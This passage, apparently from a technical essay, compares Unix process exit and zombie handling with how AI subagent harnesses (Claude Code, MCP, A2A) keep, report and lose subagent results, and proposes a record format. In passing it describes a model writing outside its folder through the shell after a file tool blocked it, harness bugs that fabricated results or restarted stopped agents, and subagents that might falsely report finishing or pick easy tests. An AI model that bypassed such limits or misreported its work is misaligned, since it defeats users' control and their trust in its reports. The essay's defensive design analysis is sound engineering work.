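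The narrower permission is hard to enforce on an agent that is already running. An ordinary Unix process can't switch another to a less privileged user ID, and a restriction on a single tool may not hold. When Li and colleagues had a real model try to write outside its folder in Gemini CLI, it succeeded through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. Telling C to leave the remaining servers alone would be even less reliable. The limit needs to be enforced outside C to be dependable. For example, the deployment service could give C a separate short-lived credential for each server and stop issuing them once the orchestrator is gone.

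## What should happen to a subagent's result when nobody is waiting for it?

The harness or supervisor should save the result, with a short record of how the subagent ended, until someone entitled to it confirms receipt. Unix keeps a finished child's exit status until its parent collects it, but if the parent is dead, init collects the status and discards it. Losing a 0 from `sort` does no harm because the sorted names are already in a file, but a subagent's report may be the only product of several hours of paid work.

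### A number and a report

Suppose subagent A finishes testing 20 minutes after orchestrator 4200 crashed. The subagent leaves a report that describes 14 failures and suggests a common cause. Because it is a process, it also leaves an exit status.

| | Exit status | Subagent's report |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A number from 0 to 255, or the signal that killed the process | Text of any length |
| Author | The program picks the number; the kernel records a fatal signal | The model |
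| Meaning | By convention, 0 is success | The reader has to interpret it |
| After sudden death | The kernel still has a status | There may be no report |
| Keeper | The kernel | The harness, if its developers provided for this |

A program partly determines its own exit status, so it can do its job badly and still exit with 0. But the kernel establishes that the process has ended. With a subagent, even the ending depends on the model, because the harness normally treats a reply with no tool request as the finished answer. A subagent could run half the tests and then reply that it has finished.

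The orchestrator also has little to check the subagent's report against, because its logs and file contents stay out of the main conversation, as Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains.

### Errors that looked like results

Li and colleagues identify five problems for which no operating-system defense carries over to agents. One is that errors arrive as text. Claude Code had such a bug until early July 2026. Anthropic's release notes for version 2.1.199 list a fix for subagents that reported API errors, such as reaching a usage limit, as successful results. If A had hit the limit before running any tests, its orchestrator could have received the error message marked as a success.

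A Unix program prints its error message as output but reports the failure separately, through its exit status. A harness needs a similar status that the model doesn't write.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the protocol for tool servers, has a separate status field, but its labels can mislead. In *Tasks*, the MCP extension for long-running tool calls, "completed" includes calls whose result is an error, and "failed" covers only errors in the protocol exchange itself. A harness that reads only the status would count a failed deployment as a success, so it must also check the error flag inside the result. Unix programmers have the same problem, because `wait` succeeds even when the child it reports on has failed.

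*Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.211* (Ishikawa, 2026) describes a change that stopped Claude Code from fabricating results for background agents that were still running. The kernel can't report a result early, because a child that is still running has no exit status to collect.

The opposite failure is a subagent that dies without any report. Wu Long's *When Your Sub-Agent Dies and Nobody Notices* retells a user's report of three subagent runs in OpenClaw that failed without producing a completion event. One stopped immediately with a permission error, but the orchestrator told the user for 40 minutes that the subagent was running. A restart of OpenClaw's Gateway killed another partway through, and the third died silently after working on eight files.

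Wu Long recommends that the runtime watch for a child's exit and create an error event on the child's behalf. Unix reports a child's exit to its parent through SIGCHLD and `wait`. But this mechanism needs a living parent, so it might not have helped with the run that the Gateway's restart killed. Exit monitoring also misses a subagent that hangs without exiting. Anthropic added a time limit for that case in April 2026, so a Claude Code subagent whose reply stalls midway now fails with an error after 10 minutes.

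### Half a result is worth keeping

Unlike an exit status, a subagent's report can be useful even when it is incomplete. If subagent A hits a rate limit after 300 of 400 tests, the orchestrator could use the 300 results and run only the remaining tests. Before version 2.1.199, Claude Code could lose such work because a subagent cut off by a rate limit or server error failed silently. The subagent now returns its partial work to its parent. Version 2.1.199 also keeps the beginning of a model's reply if a server error interrupts it, and adds a notice that the reply is incomplete. Without such a notice, the orchestrator could see 300 passing tests and conclude that all 400 had passed.

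The files that a subagent's report refers to need protection too, because a report that points to a log for details is much less useful once the log is gone. *Compare Versions* includes a fix for one type of Claude Code subagent that ran in an undocumented temporary worktree, a separate working copy of a Git repository. Claude Code could silently discard anything the subagent had written to paths that Git ignores, which is often where test logs go.

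### Announcing a result and collecting it

Unix notifies a parent that its child has ended (SIGCHLD) and lets it collect the child's status separately (`wait`), so a parent that isn't ready for the status doesn't lose it. Agent tools often combine the two steps by putting the subagent's report straight into the orchestrator's conversation, which starts a new turn.

This can go wrong if the orchestrator isn't ready to receive anything. Another post titled *Bug Report*, on Cursor's forum, describes a command-line session that crashed whenever a background subagent finished. The completion notice made Cursor resume the session with a shortened model name, which its server rejected.

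A restarted orchestrator may not know that there is a result to collect. Until a release soon after the launch of Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code's `--resume` option didn't report background subagents that had been running when the previous process exited. An orchestrator resumed this way could assign the same tests again without having read A's report.

In Unix, `wait` normally deletes a child process's record as it returns the exit status, so a parent that crashes a moment later loses both. The parent can usually manage without the status, which is only a number, but a subagent's report needs more protection. The harness should delete the report only after the collector has saved a copy and then confirmed receipt.

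### How long protocols keep a finished task

MCP and A2A, the agent-to-agent protocol, both let a client fetch a result long after asking for it. Unlike the kernel, neither protocol keeps the result until the client has collected it.

| | Unix zombie | MCP task | A2A task |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long it lasts | Until a parent collects it | Until its lifetime ends, after which the server may delete it | As long as the server's own policy allows |
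| Effect of reading it | Normally deletes it | None | None |
| Who can read it | The parent | Anyone with the task ID, if the server treats IDs as access tokens | Callers the server has authorized |
| If the reader has lost the ID | `wait` can return any finished child | The protocol has no way to list tasks | The client can ask for a list |

An MCP task's lifetime starts when the server creates the task. Suppose A runs as an MCP task with a lifetime of one hour. If A finishes after 55 minutes, the orchestrator has five minutes to fetch the report before the server may delete it. If A takes 70 minutes, the server may mark the task as failed while A is still working. The server can extend the lifetime or make it unlimited, but the protocol doesn't require either.

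Developers can easily misread this limit. In the version that Model Context Protocol (2025) describes, the client could propose a task's lifetime, counted from its creation. The Model Context Protocol documentation for C# defines the lifetime the same way and adds that the server may override the proposal. But the Python documentation describes the same setting as how long the server keeps the task after it completes. A developer who followed the Python page would expect to have an hour after A finishes to collect its report, rather than five minutes.

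The Model Context Protocol's (MCP's) designers removed the request for listing tasks because a server often can't determine which tasks belong to which caller, according to the proposal for the change. A client that loses a task's ID therefore can't retrieve the result. The specification advises clients to save IDs in durable storage so that they can resume after a crash. The harness should do this rather than the model, because one team cited in an earlier MCP proposal found that its model invented job names if it hadn't listed the real ones first.

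A2A took the opposite course and added a list request in version 1.0. Ghumare (2026) writes in *A2A v1.0* that before this change, a client that lost its task IDs also lost the work. The server must list only tasks the caller may see, and knowing a task's ID shouldn't be enough to gain access to it.

The list helps only if the server still has the task. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* sets no retention period in its rules for fetching and listing tasks, and a server that has already purged a task may report that it can't find it. According to Ghumare, the standard software library also keeps tasks in memory by default, so restarting the server erases them all unless the developer has chosen to store them in a database.

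### A finished agent can start again

The largest difference from Unix is that a process cannot resume after it exits, while an agent can continue from its saved conversation. Since November 6, 2026, Claude Code's task list has had a section for subagents that finished earlier in the session. Anthropic says a user can reopen one and send it a message, even after a restart. For example, a user could ask A which test failed first, and A would resume work to answer.

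"Finished", "dead" and "paused" are therefore harder to tell apart, and several of Claude Code's 2026 bugs came from confusing them:

- In May, Claude Code could permanently mark a completed or stopped session as a startup crash because it had briefly failed to wake, according to *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.144*. Some shell commands also stayed "Running" in task panels after their processes had exited.
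- Before version 2.1.199, `claude stop` could fail silently if Claude Code was restarting the agent at the same moment.
- Until version 2.1.211, background agents that a user had stopped could restart by themselves and carry out old prompts again, as Ishikawa reports. If a user reopened a session immediately after stopping it, Claude Code could start an empty conversation under the same session ID.

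The restarts were the most dangerous of these. If C had updated three servers before the user stopped it, rerunning its old prompt could have repeated the deployment the user had just halted.

A2A avoids some of this confusion by separating the task from the agent. Ghumare counts nine task states, four of which are final: completed, failed, canceled and rejected. Two others are for tasks waiting for input or authorization, as B is. Under A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task*, a task in a final state can't restart. A follow-up question becomes a new interaction, linked to the old one by a shared context ID. The agent can keep working, but the record of what it delivered doesn't change. Harnesses for local subagents could adopt the same rule.

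Resuming an agent can also use up part of the user's allowance. In October, Claude Code began warning subscribers when resuming an inactive conversation would use a noticeable share of their five-hour usage limit. A's report should therefore be saved even if its conversation is, because the user might otherwise have to use more of that limit to find out what A had already concluded.

### Reports that arrive late

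A Unix parent keeps its memory for as long as it runs, so it can still match PID 4210 to the job it assigned. An orchestrator may lose its record of the assignment. Claude Code can summarize a conversation of more than 200,000 tokens that the user has left idle, and the model sometimes continues from the summary. If the summary omits A's assignment, A's report will look like an unexplained list of test failures, and the orchestrator may ignore it or start fixing code that another agent has since rewritten.

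A late report should therefore come with the request that led to it. The harness can save A's original prompt and attach it, along with the date and the version of the code A tested.

Messages can also reach the wrong agent. Before version 2.1.199, if a new agent took an earlier agent's name, Claude Code could silently send it messages meant for the earlier one, a problem similar to PID reuse in Unix. Claude Code now detects the mismatch and prompts the sender to choose the recipient again.

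Cancelled work can produce late results too. An MCP client may delete everything it has stored about a task as soon as it asks the server to cancel, but the server may finish the task anyway. If C's harness deleted its record of the update to the fourth server, it could no longer find out whether the update had gone through. It should keep the task's ID until it knows how the task ended.

### Unread results can hold private data

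A zombie's record holds little more than a few numbers, so it can stay for months without revealing much. But a subagent's saved conversation may contain source code, customer records or a password that a command printed. Since October 14, Claude Code's local transcripts have also recorded the system prompt, tools and parameters of every request to the model.

Uncollected results therefore need a deadline, which zombies don't have. Claude Code removes old background jobs after 30 days, although a bug fixed in mid-2026 left their worktrees behind. Cleanup has to cover every copy of the data. It also shouldn't be silent, or the user loses the work much as they would with init. The harness could warn the user before the deadline, then delete the contents and keep a one-line entry recording that A's report expired unread.

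### A minimal record

No existing standard prescribes the following record. It is a proposal inferred from the failures above, with subagent A as the example.

| Field | Entry for A | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An ID that the harness never reuses | Messages that reach a newer agent with the same name |
| Request | The full prompt, its date and the orchestrator that sent it | A report that its reader can't place |
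| State | "Finished", set by the harness | Errors that pass as results, and stopped agents that restart |
| Evidence | Exit status 1 from the test command | A false claim that every test passed |
| Output | Where the report and logs are, and whether they are complete | Lost or misread partial work |
| Collection | Who may collect the report, who has done so and when | Two agents acting on one report |
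| Deletion | Separate dates for the report and the conversation | Private data kept indefinitely |

The state should distinguish at least running, paused, finished, failed and stopped by the user. The harness should never restart an agent that the user stopped unless it receives a new request. Only one collector at a time should be able to claim the report, just as only one `wait` call normally gets an exit status. Otherwise the user and a restarted orchestrator might each assign an agent to fix the same 14 failures.

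The evidence field in the agent's record includes the Unix exit status of the test command. A's model writes the report, but the test command is an ordinary process, so the harness can save its status without relying on the model. If A reports that everything passed but the command returned 1, the collector should check the log. A status of 0 is weaker evidence, because the model chose the command and may have run only tests that were likely to pass.
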